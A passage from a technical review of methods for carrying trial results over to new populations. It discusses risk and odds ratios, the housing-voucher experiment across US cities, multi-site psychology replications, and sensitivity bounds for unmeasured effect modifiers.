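| Aceh, Indonesia | 1.06% | 0.78% | 0.73 | 0.29 points |
| West Java, Indonesia | 4.59% | 3.22% | 0.70 | 1.37 points |
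| Sarlahi, Nepal | 1.48% | 1.05% | 0.71 | 0.44 points |

Using the Aceh trial and West Java's untreated death rate, they predicted that 3.3% of treated children in West Java would die, close to the actual 3.2%. Assuming a constant risk difference would have given 4.3%. But the 95% interval for their prediction is 2.5% to 4.4%, so the Aceh data alone can't rule out 4.3%.

The model behind this prediction assumes that every death comes from diseases that vitamin A can affect, such as measles and diarrhoea. Suppose supplements prevent 30% of those deaths and no others. The risk ratio is then 0.70 where such diseases cause all deaths and 0.85 where they cause half, although the supplements work equally well in both places. Cinelli and Pearl therefore advise caution in places where other causes of death are more common. For a similar reason, Huitfeldt and colleagues do not apply the rule for preventive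 treatments to death from any cause, since hardly any treatment could protect someone against every cause of death.

### Odds ratios and hazard ratios

A ratio that is the same for every kind of person may still be different for the whole population. Colnet and colleagues describe an invented population in which a treatment raises the risk of an event from 20% to 60% in women and from 0.6% to 3.5% in men. The treatment multiplies the odds of avoiding the event by about 0.17 in each sex, but by 0.26 in the whole population. Confounding doesn't explain the difference, because the treated and untreated groups contain the same share of women.

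Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a population is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The risk difference is collapsible, with each group's share of the population as its weight. So is the risk ratio, but the weights are each group's share of the people who would have the event without treatment:

RR* = Σ_z RR(z) P*(z | Y(0) = 1).

For the survival ratio, the weights are shares of those who would not have the event. The odds ratio has no such weights, and it depends on the mix of people even when everyone responds the same way. In the invented population, women make up 9% and the overall odds ratio is 0.26. If women made up 80%, it would be 0.20.

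Analysts can avoid part of this problem by converting each group's odds ratio into a risk before averaging. But people within each group still differ in risk for unmeasured reasons. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) explains that odds and hazard ratios may therefore not carry over even within groups that match on every effect modifier, whereas risk ratios do. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that matching two populations on whatever determines individual responses can't guarantee equal odds ratios unless the populations also have equal risks or the treatment does nothing.

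*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites an argument by Doi and colleagues in favour of the odds ratio. They argue that the same odds ratio can hold at any baseline risk, while a large risk ratio implies a risk above 100% if the baseline risk is high enough. A constant odds ratio is therefore always possible, but that is no reason to expect one. In the roulette trials, the odds ratio falls from 21 to 3.

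A hazard ratio compares the rates of events among people who have not yet had one, and this group changes over time. Suppose half the participants in a trial are frail and die at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the rest die at 0.05 a year, and the treatment halves both rates. After five years, about 10% of untreated survivors and 25% of treated survivors are frail, because the treatment has kept more frail people alive. The hazard ratio among survivors is then 0.86, although the treatment still halves everyone's rate. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) derives this kind of drift mathematically. The drift matters much less when few participants have an event, as in the blood-pressure trials.

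Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is usually the easiest measure to carry over to a new setting, because researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's additive effect. Their argument makes most sense for outcomes without a ceiling, such as a pain score that a drug lowers by a fixed amount. For yes-or-no outcomes, they accept Russian roulette as a counterexample.

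### Using a stable ratio in practice

If the risk ratio is the same in source and target for people with the same characteristics z, the risk under treatment in the target is

P*(Y(1) = 1) = Σ_z RR(z) P*(Y(0) = 1 | z) P*(z).

Researchers still need a sound trial and overlap between the trial and target populations. They also need an unconfounded estimate of the untreated risk in the target population. Methods that assume stable outcomes do not require this estimate.

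*Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (Robertson, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two assumptions using a trial of lung-cancer screening in 51,274 current and former heavy smokers. The target was the American population eligible for the trial, represented by 951 people in a national survey. Low-dose CT screening was not yet readily available, so the survey showed outcomes without it.

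| Risk of death within six years | Without CT screening | With CT screening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the trial | 6.8% | 6.3% | 0.53 points |
| In the target, assuming stable outcomes | 8.7% | 8.0% | 0.62 points |
| In the target, assuming a stable risk ratio | 15.0% | 13.7% | 1.23 points |

The survey's actual risk without CT screening was 15.0%. Adjusting for age, smoking, existing illnesses and other characteristics closed less than a quarter of the gap between the trial and the country, so the assumption of stable outcomes clearly fails. (The trial's control group had chest X-rays, but another large trial had found that these did not reduce deaths.)

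This does not confirm the assumption of a stable ratio, because the 15.0% in the last row comes straight from the survey and was bound to match. Robertson and colleagues cite Sheps's rule for preventive treatments, but their outcome is death from any cause, which Huitfeldt and colleagues exclude. If the extra deaths in the target came mainly from heart disease and other conditions that lung screening can't prevent, the reduction would be nearer to the trial's 0.53 points than to 1.23.

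Sometimes the target's records cover only people who received the treatment. Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, estimate the risk these people would have faced without treatment by dividing their observed risk by the trials' risk ratio. If 14% of treated patients die and the risk ratio is 0.7, then 20% would have died untreated, and the treatment prevented 6 deaths per 100 patients. The method needs only the published ratio from the trials, but that ratio must also hold for the patients doctors choose to treat. Shook-Sa and colleagues apply it to hormone-blocking therapy in England and count only deaths from breast cancer, which avoids the problem of unrelated deaths. They warn that a hazard ratio carried over from trials may be wrong whenever trial participants and ordinary patients differ in their underlying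 risk.

A stable effect can also link two trials that share a treatment. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, wanted to know how much better the psoriasis drug etanercept was than a placebo among participants in the ACCEPT trial. ACCEPT had compared etanercept only with another drug, ustekinumab, but a second trial, PHOENIX 1, had compared ustekinumab with a placebo. The outcome was an improvement of at least 75% on a severity score after 12 weeks.

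The estimate that assumes stable average outcomes uses the second trial's placebo results directly, adjusted for patients' characteristics, and shows a benefit of 52 percentage points (95% interval 42 to 58). The estimate that assumes a stable effect subtracts one trial's comparison with ustekinumab from the other's. It is 56 points (42 to 66) when the trials are linked through the lower dose of ustekinumab and 49 points (35 to 60) when they are linked through the higher dose. The effect assumed to be stable here is a difference between two probabilities, although the paper also derives a version for ratios. Both approaches assume that taking part in a trial does not itself affect the outcome.

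In the raw figures, 70.3% of patients on the lower dose of ustekinumab improved in ACCEPT and 67.1% in PHOENIX 1, where 4.0% improved on the placebo. Assuming a constant difference between drug and placebo implies that 7.2% of ACCEPT's patients would have improved on a placebo, whereas assuming a constant ratio would have given 4.2%. The two estimates are close because ustekinumab worked about equally well in both trials. ACCEPT had no placebo group, so we can't check which is right.

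## Housing vouchers tested in several American cities

Researchers can check a transported effect if someone has also run the experiment in the target setting. The Moving to Opportunity experiment allows such checks because the US housing department tested the same vouchers in five cities: Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. About 4,600 low-income families with children living in public housing volunteered between 1994 and 1998.

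*Housing mobility protects against alcohol use for children with socioemotional health vulnerabilities* describes how the department randomly assigned the families to three groups. One group received help finding a home and vouchers that they could use only in neighbourhoods where fewer than 10% of households were poor. Another received ordinary Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy with no such restriction. The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing. Over the study period, control families lived in neighbourhoods with an average poverty rate of about 40%, and the rate for the Section 8 group was seven percentage points lower.

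The effects on children were mixed. *Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence* reports that a 2003 evaluation found less delinquency and risky behaviour among girls whose families received vouchers, but not among boys. In the final survey, 10 to 15 years after families joined, 6.2% of boys in the low-poverty voucher group had had post-traumatic stress disorder in the past year, compared with 1.9% of boys in the control group.

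The effects also differed by city. In her talk *Bringing context into focus*, the epidemiologist Kara Rudolph (2018) showed that the estimated effect on boys' marijuana use varied between Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. The 2003 evaluators wrote that with only five cities, "it was simply not possible to disentangle the underlying factors" behind such differences.

### Composition or context

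Rudolph divides the possible explanations into composition, meaning the people, and context, meaning the place, such as its housing market or schools. For example, if vouchers help children more when their parents finished high school, and more parents in one city did, composition will make the average effect larger there. In a selection diagram, an S points to the families' characteristics if composition differs, and to the outcome if context acts directly on it. Reweighting can correct for differences in composition but not for this direct effect of context.

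Most earlier analyses of the experiment had included the city as a control variable in a regression. This allows marijuana use, for example, to be more common in one city than in another, but it assumes that a voucher changes it by the same amount everywhere. A few analyses estimated a separate effect for each city, which assumes that one city's results are no guide to another's. Rudolph proposed testing how much carries over. For the effect of a voucher offer on dropping out of school, the test has four steps:

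1. Use Boston's data to model how the chance of dropping out depends on the offer and on a family's characteristics.
2. Hide the dropout records from Los Angeles, but keep everything else known about the families there.
3. Use the Boston model to predict each Los Angeles child's chance of dropping out with and without the offer, and average the difference.
4. Estimate the actual effect in Los Angeles from the hidden records, and compare it with the prediction.

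Rudolph calculated the prediction by direct standardisation, with doubly robust estimators like those used for the blood-pressure trials. If the prediction matches the actual effect, Rudolph attributes the difference between the cities largely to composition. If not, Rudolph attributes it largely to context.

Both conclusions need some care. After a mismatch, "context" includes any personal characteristics that nobody measured, and the measured characteristics can include features of the place. *Efficiently transporting causal (in)direct effects to new populations under intermediate confounding* (Rudolph and Díaz, 2020) adjusts for the poverty of each family's original neighbourhood and for whether the parents felt unsafe there at night. Two averages can also match by accident if the Boston model predicts too large an effect for some Los Angeles families and too small an effect for others.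 Rudolph and Díaz note that when outcomes from the target are available, researchers can directly test whether the whole outcome model is the same in both places.

### The results for each outcome

For school dropout, the prediction for Los Angeles was close to the effect observed there, so Rudolph concluded that composition explained most of the difference from Boston. The talk shows these estimates on a graph, without numerical values. Rudolph ran the same comparison for marijuana use, also from Boston to Los Angeles, and for behavioural problems, from New York to Los Angeles. Rudolph did not list either among the effects that failed to transport.

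Both failures were in mental health. For major depression, adjusting for composition did not help explain why the cities differed. For generalised anxiety disorder, the assumptions for transport did not hold, so the test could not separate composition from context. Rudolph considers such failures useful because they support estimating each city's effect separately. *A novel decomposition to explain heterogeneity in observational and randomized studies* (2022) gives a milder account of the same research, reporting that family characteristics and voucher use explained some, but not all, of the differences in depression and anxiety.

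### A match inside a wide interval

In *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects*, Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023) returned to behavioural problems. They used data on about 1,200 children in New York and 850 in Los Angeles who were five or younger when their families joined the experiment. The treatment in this analysis is moving with a voucher, and a negative estimate means fewer behavioural problems in adolescence.

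| Effect of moving on behavioural problems | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from its own outcomes | −0.0245 | −0.0589 to 0.0095 |
| Los Angeles, from its own outcomes | 0.0012 | −0.0364 to 0.0387 |
| Los Angeles, predicted by adjusting for all characteristics | 0.0295 | −0.1022 to 0.1611 |
| Los Angeles, predicted by adjusting for two chosen effect modifiers | −0.0054 | −0.0398 to 0.0290 |
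| Los Angeles, predicted with weights learned from the data | −0.0011 | −0.0385 to 0.0363 |

The researchers say that all three methods correctly predicted that moving would have no effect in Los Angeles. This is very weak evidence for the first method, because its interval is so wide that it would also have included the right answer if moving had been four times as beneficial in Los Angeles as in New York, or if the harm in Los Angeles had been six times as large as the benefit in New York. The method's estimate, 0.0295, is also further from the Los Angeles result than New York's unadjusted effect is.

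The other two predictions are much closer to 0.0012, but the true effects in the two cities may differ little. The estimates differ by 0.026, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so chance could account for the whole difference. Simply assuming that New York's effect applied in Los Angeles would also have passed the test, since −0.0245 lies inside the Los Angeles interval.

A more demanding test would use two cities whose effects clearly differ and a prediction precise enough to rule out the source city's effect. Even the interval from −0.0398 to 0.0290 includes the effects observed in both cities. Four cities can be paired as source and target in twelve ways for each outcome, and predicting well in most of these pairs would be more convincing than doing so in only one.

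### Adjusting for fewer characteristics

The first prediction is so imprecise because it treats every recorded characteristic as a possible effect modifier that differs between the cities. Matching the target on a characteristic that doesn't modify the effect adds noise without removing bias.

Suppose 10% of the 1,000 families in a source trial live in low-rise buildings, compared with 90% in the target, and building type doesn't affect how families respond. To match the target, an analyst gives each low-rise family a weight of 9 and every other family a weight of 1/9. The weighted trial's effective sample size is about 123, so it is about as informative as an unweighted trial of 123 families. When the analyst matches on dozens of characteristics, some combination of them often predicts almost perfectly which city a family lives in, which makes the weights even more extreme.

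To avoid this, Rudolph and colleagues named five effect modifiers: the child's gender, whether the child was Black, whether a parent was under 18 when the child was born, whether anyone in the household had a disability, and whether a parent had finished high school. They treated only household disability and parental high-school graduation as differing between New York and Los Angeles. Adjusting for these two produced an interval about a quarter as wide as the full adjustment. They would have needed about 15 times as many children to gain as much precision from a larger sample alone.

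Researchers can also use this approach when the target's records contain only a few characteristics. But if they leave out a modifier that differs between the cities, their estimate will be biased, and the narrow interval will not reflect that bias.

The last method in the table does not require a list. It uses all the characteristics to predict how much moving would affect each child, then weights the New York children by that predicted effect alone. It therefore treats children with the same predicted effect as interchangeable, however else they differ. The method isn't doubly robust, because it fails if the predicted effects are wrong.

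Adjusting for fewer variables can improve or reduce precision. In simulations with 10,000 people, adjusting only for the modifiers that differed cut the variance by 77% in one scenario but doubled it in another. In the second scenario, the weights based on the full set of variables happened to give little influence to the people whose outcomes varied most.

### When families do not use the voucher

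Some families that were offered a voucher never used it to move. This makes the effect of the offer harder to transport if the share that moves differs between cities. Suppose moving lowers every child's chance of dropping out by 10 percentage points, and 80% of families use the voucher in the source city but only 40% in the target city. The offer then lowers dropout by 8 points in the source and 4 in the target. An analyst who adjusted only for the families' characteristics would predict 8 points in the target and, on finding 4, might wrongly conclude that moving lowers dropout less there.

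Rudolph and van der Laan therefore developed estimators for three effects in *Double Robust Estimation of Encouragement-design Intervention Effects Transported Across Sites* (2015). The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of the offer on everyone who receives it, whether or not they move. The complier effect is the effect on families who would move with an offer but not without one. The third is the effect of moving itself.

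To predict the intention-to-treat effect, researchers hide the target's outcomes but keep its records of who moved. With X for the offer, u for whether a family moves and z for its characteristics,

E*[Y | do(x)] = Σ_z Σ_u E[Y | x, u, z] P*(u | x, z) P*(z).

This is the formula from the cholesterol example with the families' characteristics added. The first factor comes from the source and the other two from the target. In the invented case it gives the correct 4 points.

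The formula has the same weakness here as in the cholesterol example, because an unmeasured factor may influence both who moves and what happens to them afterwards. Suppose all children have the same risk of dropping out if they stay, but moving lowers it by 15 points for the keenest 40% of families and by 5 points for the next 40%. In the source, both groups move, so the offer lowers the risk by an average of 8 points overall and 10 among families that move. If only the keenest families move in the target, the formula predicts an effect of 4 points, but the true effect is 6.

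The estimates of the effect of moving itself, in the table above, depend on a similar assumption. The housing department randomised the offer, not the move, so the researchers had to assume that children who moved were comparable to children who didn't move but had the same measured characteristics.

Baltimore would have been a hard test of these methods. According to *Causal mediation with instrumental variables* (2021), Section 8 vouchers made families more likely to move to low-poverty neighbourhoods in the other cities, but not in Baltimore. Another housing programme was also running there at the time. Researchers usually leave Baltimore out for these reasons, so the published tests cover only cities where the vouchers worked roughly as intended.

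### When the effect runs through schools and neighbourhoods

Families that move can still end up with very different schools. Among girls, the vouchers' effect through schools reduced behavioural problems in Los Angeles and New York but increased them in Chicago. Rudolph and Díaz tried to predict the Chicago result using data on about 1,000 girls in the other two cities, together with the characteristics, voucher use and schools of about 600 girls in Chicago. They used eight measures of each girl's schooling, including her schools' rankings, how many schools she had attended, and the share of pupils who received free or reduced-price lunches.

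They defined the effect through schools by imagining that every family receives an offer. They then compared girls' behaviour in two situations. In one, each girl has schools drawn at random from those that similar girls attend when their families have an offer. In the other, the schools come from those that similar girls attend without one. With m for the school measures, the effect is

Σ_z Σ_u Σ_m E[Y | X = 1, u, m, z] P*(u | X = 1, z) [P*(m | X = 1, z) − P*(m | X = 0, z)] P*(z).

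Only the first factor comes from Los Angeles and New York. The term in square brackets is the change that vouchers caused in the schools girls attended in Chicago. If vouchers moved girls to better schools in some cities and worse ones in others, the effect could be positive in one city and negative in another, even if girls everywhere responded to a given school in the same way.

The predicted effect for Chicago was 0.0043 (95% interval −0.0150 to 0.0237), about half the observed effect of 0.0089 (0.0007 to 0.0171). Rudolph and Díaz call the two similar. The prediction has the right sign, but its interval includes zero and a sizeable benefit, so it did not really predict harm. A second estimator applied to the same data gave 0.0153 (−0.0150 to 0.0420), nearly twice the observed effect.

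Rudolph and Díaz are least confident in the assumption that girls with the same characteristics, voucher use and schools behave alike in every city. Differences in the local economy, the housing market or segregation could make it false.

Rudolph, Williams and Díaz discuss another drawback of the definition in *Nonparametric estimators of interventional (transported) direct and indirect effects* (2022). Suppose vouchers change which school some girls attend, but school affects the behaviour only of other girls. Then no girl's behaviour changes because a voucher changed her school, yet the formula can still give a nonzero effect. The same problem arose with the text-message reminders.

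The same paper separates the effect through schools from the effects through neighbourhood poverty and through the number of times a girl moved home or changed school. Neighbourhood poverty affects which schools are available, so an analyst studying the effect through schools should adjust for it. An analyst studying the effect through neighbourhood poverty should not adjust for schools, because part of that effect runs through them. With one estimator, the estimated increase in girls' behavioural problems across the four cities was 0.020 (0.008 to 0.031) through neighbourhood poverty, but 0.006 (−0.005 to 0.017) through all the paths combined.

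All these calculations require mediator records from the target, and these are often incomplete. *Disparate Effect Of Missing Mediators On Transportability of Causal Effects* (2024) examines this problem with parental health as the mediator, treating each of the four cities in turn as the target and the other three as the source. It varies the bias from missing health records separately for minority and majority families to find how much missing data would make the transported effect statistically insignificant.

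## The same psychology experiments run at 65 sites

The voucher experiment ran in only five cities, so it offers few pairs of source and target. Psychologists have created far more pairs by having many laboratories repeat the same experiments to see which findings hold up. In the Many Labs 1 project, researchers repeated 13 findings at 36 sites. One concerned whether people choose differently when a problem mentions gains instead of losses, and another, differences between men and women in their implicit attitudes to mathematics. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories repeated experiments on moral judgement with 29 groups of participants around the world. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) used both projects to test methods of transport on 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

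An experiment run at 36 sites gives 36 × 35 = 1,260 pairs of source and target. These pairs are not independent, because a single unusual site appears in 70 of them, but they are still much better evidence than one comparison of Boston with Los Angeles.

Conditions were also close to ideal for transport. The laboratories followed the same procedure and measured the same outcomes, so the treatment was nearly identical everywhere. The head of the Pipeline project invited only laboratories whose participants were expected to show the original effect, while Many Labs 1 accepted laboratories that volunteered, without this condition. The main weakness is that the recorded characteristics were mostly demographic: age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

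### Using prediction intervals to test an assumption

For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues did the following:

1. They took all the data from the source, but only the participants' characteristics from the target.
2. They predicted the target's result under some assumption about how the sites differ, and put a 95% prediction interval around it.
3. They checked whether the result at the target site lay inside the interval.

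Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the target's result. If the assumption is true, coverage should be about 95%. If coverage is much lower, the sites differ in some way that the assumption rules out.

These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals because they also allow for sampling error in the target's estimate. The researchers had to compare their predictions with that estimate because the true effect at the target is unknown. Suppose each site has 200 participants, half of them treated, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. Each site's estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.2. If the source finds an effect of 0.5 and the populations are the same, the interval for the target's estimate runs from about 0.11 to 0.89.

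Intervals that assumed no difference between sites had coverage below 95%, so the sites did differ. Jin and colleagues then adjusted for the measured characteristics with a doubly robust estimator of the kind used for the blood-pressure trials, and separately with entropy balancing, which chooses weights that make the source's average characteristics match the target's. Coverage was still too low, and sometimes lower than without adjustment, because the new intervals underestimated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the target's results than the unadjusted ones.

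### How much do measured characteristics explain?

A study of job programmes reached a similar conclusion. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) analysed several multi-site trials of welfare-to-work programmes, which try to move people from benefits into jobs. They reweighted every site to the same mix of participants to separate the influence of who took part from that of the setting. According to Jin and colleagues, participants' measured characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

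A 2016 study by Holger Kern and colleagues seems to conflict with this. In another set of experiments run at several sites, they found that adjusted predictions were unbiased when averaged over the sites. Jin and colleagues reply that errors can average zero and still be large. If a method predicts an effect of 10 points at two sites, and the true effects are 4 and 16, it has no bias on average but is wrong by 6 points at both. An official who plans to run a programme in one town needs the error there to be small.

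Other researchers doubt that effects vary much between settings. Many Labs 1 reported in 2014 that most effects differed little between American and foreign samples, or between people who took part online and in a laboratory. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project led by Richard Klein, repeated 28 findings with samples from 36 countries and territories. All but one of the effects varied only slightly, if at all, from sample to sample.

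These results are compatible with the low coverage that Jin and colleagues found. Suppose the true effects vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.1, which most psychologists would call slight. Intervals that ignore this variation have about 89% coverage with 200 participants per site, but about 58% with 2,000, because larger samples narrow the intervals without reducing the variation between sites. A failed coverage test therefore shows that the sites differ, but not that they differ enough to matter for a decision. For an effect of 0.5, it may not matter that the next site's effect is 0.4 or 0.6.

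### Comparing covariate shift with conditional shift

Earlier studies had concluded that conditional shift is usually larger than covariate shift. To compare the two, researchers split the difference between the target's effect and the source's into two parts. With τ(z) for the average effect among people with characteristics z, the difference is

Σ_z τ(z) [P*(z) − P(z)] + Σ_z [τ*(z) − τ(z)] P*(z).

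The part before the plus sign comes from covariate shift and the part after it from conditional shift.

Jin and colleagues argue that the raw sizes of these parts are misleading, because each depends on how strongly the effect varies with the characteristics as well as on how much the populations differ. Suppose people at the target are one standard deviation older, which raises the effect by 0.01, and differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on some unmeasured trait, which raises it by 0.05. The conditional part is then five times the covariate part, even though the populations differ ten times as much in age as in the unmeasured trait.

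They therefore measure both shifts in standard deviations. For L uncorrelated characteristics, the size of the covariate shift is

t = √[ (1/L) Σ_l (E*[Z_l] − E[Z_l])² / Var(Z_l) ],

which is roughly the typical difference between the two sites on one characteristic. To measure the conditional shift, they give each participant a score whose average equals the treatment effect. If half the participants are treated, the score is 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one. They divide the conditional part by s, the standard deviation of whatever the measured characteristics don't explain in this score.

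Measured like this, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift for most pairs of sites. The two also tended to rise together. Both were usually larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. This is useful because an analyst can calculate t before anyone runs the experiment at the target, and can then use it as a limit on the conditional shift. The resulting interval for the target's estimate is

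adjusted estimate ± t × s.

For an outcome centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, s is about 2 if the measured characteristics explain little. With t = 0.3 and an adjusted estimate of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1. This reflects the uncertainty better than an interval of 0.11 to 0.89, but it no longer rules out an effect of zero.

If researchers have already run other experiments at the same sites, they can do better by checking how large the conditional shift was relative to t in those experiments. Jin and colleagues also tried worst-case bounds, which allow the outcomes to differ in the most damaging way up to an overall limit. They set that limit using the actual differences between the sites, which nobody would know in practice.

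| Assumption about source and target | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Too low | Too narrow |
| Only measured characteristics differ | Too low, sometimes lower than with no adjustment | Too narrow |
| Worst possible difference within a limit | At least 95% | Very wide |
| Conditional shift is no larger than covariate shift | At least 95% for most hypotheses | Much narrower than the worst-case bounds |
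| Conditional shift relative to t is as in other experiments at the same sites | Close to 95% | Close to the width chosen with the true shifts known |

### The random-shift model

It is not obvious why differences in age or income should predict differences in unmeasured traits. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which populations differ through many small random changes. The model divides the source population into a huge number of equally large groups, defined by every characteristic that matters, measured or not. It then multiplies each group's share by its own random factor to create the target population. The factors do not favour any direction, so the average of every characteristic tends to shift by about the same number of standard deviations. The size of the shift in the measured characteristics is therefore a guide to its size in the unmeasured ones.

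In this model, if ψ is any quantity recorded for each participant, the difference between its averages at the two sites has variance

(1/n + 1/n*) Var(ψ) + δ² Var(E[ψ | Z, U]),

where n and n* are the sample sizes, δ is the strength of the random changes, and U stands for the unmeasured characteristics. The left-hand term is ordinary sampling error. The other term is the real difference between the populations. It involves only the variation in ψ that comes from what people are like, because researchers assign the treatment with the same probability at every site.

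This is why the conditional shift is usually smaller. A participant's score depends heavily on whether they were assigned to treatment, and that part of its variation doesn't shift. Suppose individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the populations differ by 0.3 standard deviations on a typical characteristic. The average effect then typically moves by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the interval above allows for a movement of 0.6. The extra width also has to cover sampling error, because the formula has no separate term for it.

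When two sites are nearly identical, the interval may be too narrow. If each site has 200 participants from the same population, their measured characteristics differ only by chance, so t is about 0.1 and the interval extends only 0.2 either side of the estimate. That is one standard error, so coverage is about 68%. The model therefore doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, and the good coverage in the two projects was observed at sites that differed noticeably from one another.

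### Where the pattern should and should not hold

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to projects like these, where researchers tried to keep everything the same and the differences were unintended. They don't expect the pattern to hold if one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people, or if researchers change the experimental materials on purpose. The model also assumes everyone takes the treatment they are assigned, so it does not cover experiments like the voucher trial, where many families never moved.

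The method fails if researchers choose participants so that the measured characteristics match exactly, because t is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, however much the two populations differ in other ways.

They also tried the method on data from 13 groups of participants, recruited online and offline, that other researchers had chosen for their expected differences. The covariate shift was again larger than the conditional shift for most pairs. The intervals reached the intended coverage but were much wider than necessary, probably because researchers who want diverse samples choose them for differences they can see, which increases t more than it increases the unmeasured differences. Using results from some of the groups to set the width for the rest made the intervals much narrower.

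None of this helps much if the people choosing the sites favour places where they expect a programme to work, because that pushes the unmeasured differences in one direction.

### How strong would an unmeasured modifier have to be?

An analyst who suspects that a particular modifier is missing can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how much error the omission could cause. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) gives a simple formula for this error. Let U now be a single unmeasured modifier, and suppose each extra unit of U changes the treatment effect by β.

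1. Among people with characteristics z, the average effect in the source is τ₀(z) + β E[U | z], where τ₀(z) is the effect when U is zero.
2. In the target it is τ₀(z) + β E*[U | z], because people with the same z and the same U respond alike in both places.
3. The gap is β (E*[U | z] − E[U | z]). Averaging it over the target's mix of people gives

true target effect = adjusted estimate + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much more of U the target has than the source, after adjusting for the measured characteristics. The error is the strength of the modifier times its imbalance, so it disappears if either is zero.

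Kurella Tamura and colleagues used SPRINT to estimate that intensive blood-pressure treatment would lower the four-year risk of a cardiovascular event by 5.1 percentage points among veterans with kidney disease. Almost nobody in SPRINT took SGLT2 inhibitors. If 30% of the veterans now take them, Δ = 0.3 in the formula, and the drugs would have to change the effect of intensive treatment by 5.1/0.3 = 17 points to cancel the predicted benefit. Intensive treatment would then have to raise the risk by about 12 points among people on the drugs, which is hard to believe.

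A smaller change is more plausible. If the benefit is 4 points lower for people on the drugs, the error is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, and the estimate falls to 3.9. Analysts who don't know the direction of the error can extend the confidence interval by 1.2 points at each end. The original interval ran from a reduction of 9.8 points to an increase of 3.2, so the new one runs from a reduction of 11.0 to an increase of 4.4. Sampling error is a much bigger problem here than the missing drug.

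Many possible modifiers, such as motivation, have no natural unit. For these, Asiaee and colleagues replace β and Δ with two shares between 0 and 1. One is the share of the remaining variation in individual effects that U explains, and the other is the share of the remaining variation in trial membership that U explains. An error of size B is possible only if the product of the two shares is at least

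Var(G) × (1 − R²) × (B/σ)².

Here G is 1 for people in the trial and 0 for people in the target sample, R² is the share of the variation in G that the measured characteristics explain, and σ is the standard deviation of individual effects among people with the same measured characteristics. This version also requires the imbalance to be the same at every z.

If half the records come from the trial, Var(G) is 0.25. With R² = 0.2 and B equal to half of σ, the threshold is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05. To reach this threshold, a modifier that explained 20% of the remaining variation in effects would also have to explain 25% of the remaining variation in who was in the trial. Analysts can compare the threshold with the product of these two shares for each characteristic they measured. If age has the largest product, at 0.02, the missing modifier's product would have to be two and a half times as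 large.

Analysts cannot observe σ, because they never see both potential outcomes for the same person, so they have to report results for a range of values. The comparison with age is also reassuring only if the unmeasured modifiers resemble the measured ones. The psychology projects give some evidence that the two are similarly imbalanced. But in the welfare-to-work trials, whatever made the sites differ had far more influence than anything recorded about the participants, so unmeasured modifiers may be much stronger than measured ones.

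Asiaee and colleagues ran simulations in which they built an interval from the limit on the error, without allowing for sampling error. The interval never contained the true effect when they set the modifier's strength too low, and always contained it when they set the strength at or above its true value. The method therefore shows what follows from a guess about the modifier, but it can't correct a bad guess.

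### Sharp bounds on the target effect

Besides missing modifiers, conditional shift can arise if the target's clinics deliver the treatment differently or if one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, limit the size of the shift without naming its cause. They assume that, among people with the same measured characteristics and the same treatment, every outcome is at most Λ times and at least 1/Λ times as common in the target as in the trial. If Λ = 1, there is no conditional shift. For larger values, they derive sharp bounds, meaning the narrowest range that is certain to contain the target effect.

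To find the highest possible average outcome, an analyst sorts the trial's outcomes, multiplies the weight of the highest ones by Λ and divides the weight of the rest by Λ, choosing the cutoff so that the weights still add up to 1. With Λ = 2, the top third of outcomes counts for two thirds of the total and the bottom two thirds count for one third. Sorting the outcomes in the opposite order gives the lowest possible average. The largest possible effect combines the highest average under treatment with the lowest average without it, and the smallest possible effect combines the lowest average under treatment with the highest average without it.

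The calculation is simpler for an uncommon yes-or-no outcome, because the risk in the target can then be anything from the predicted risk divided by Λ to the predicted risk times Λ. Robertson and colleagues adjusted a lung-cancer screening trial to match the American population and predicted a risk of death of 8.7% without CT screening and 8.0% with it. The benefit could be zero once 8.7/Λ equals 8.0 × Λ, which happens at Λ = √(8.7/8.0), or about 1.04. The predicted benefit would therefore disappear if the risk without screening were about 4% lower than predicted and the risk with screening about 4% higher.

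The actual shift was far larger. In the survey, the risk without screening was 15.0%, 1.72 times the predicted risk, so the true Λ must be at least 1.72. At that value, the bounds range from a reduction in deaths of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 9.

These bounds are so wide because they include cases where the risk rises among screened people but falls among unscreened people in the same population. Poorer health in the target population would more likely raise both risks. If it raised them in the same proportion, the risk ratio would not change, and the benefit would be the 1.23 points that Robertson and colleagues calculated by assuming a stable ratio.

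## Home energy reports and the choice of where to experiment

Experiments often take place wherever an organisation is willing to host them, and the willing organisations may be the ones where the treatment works best. The American company Opower tested the same treatment in so many places that an economist could measure how much this selection affects the results.

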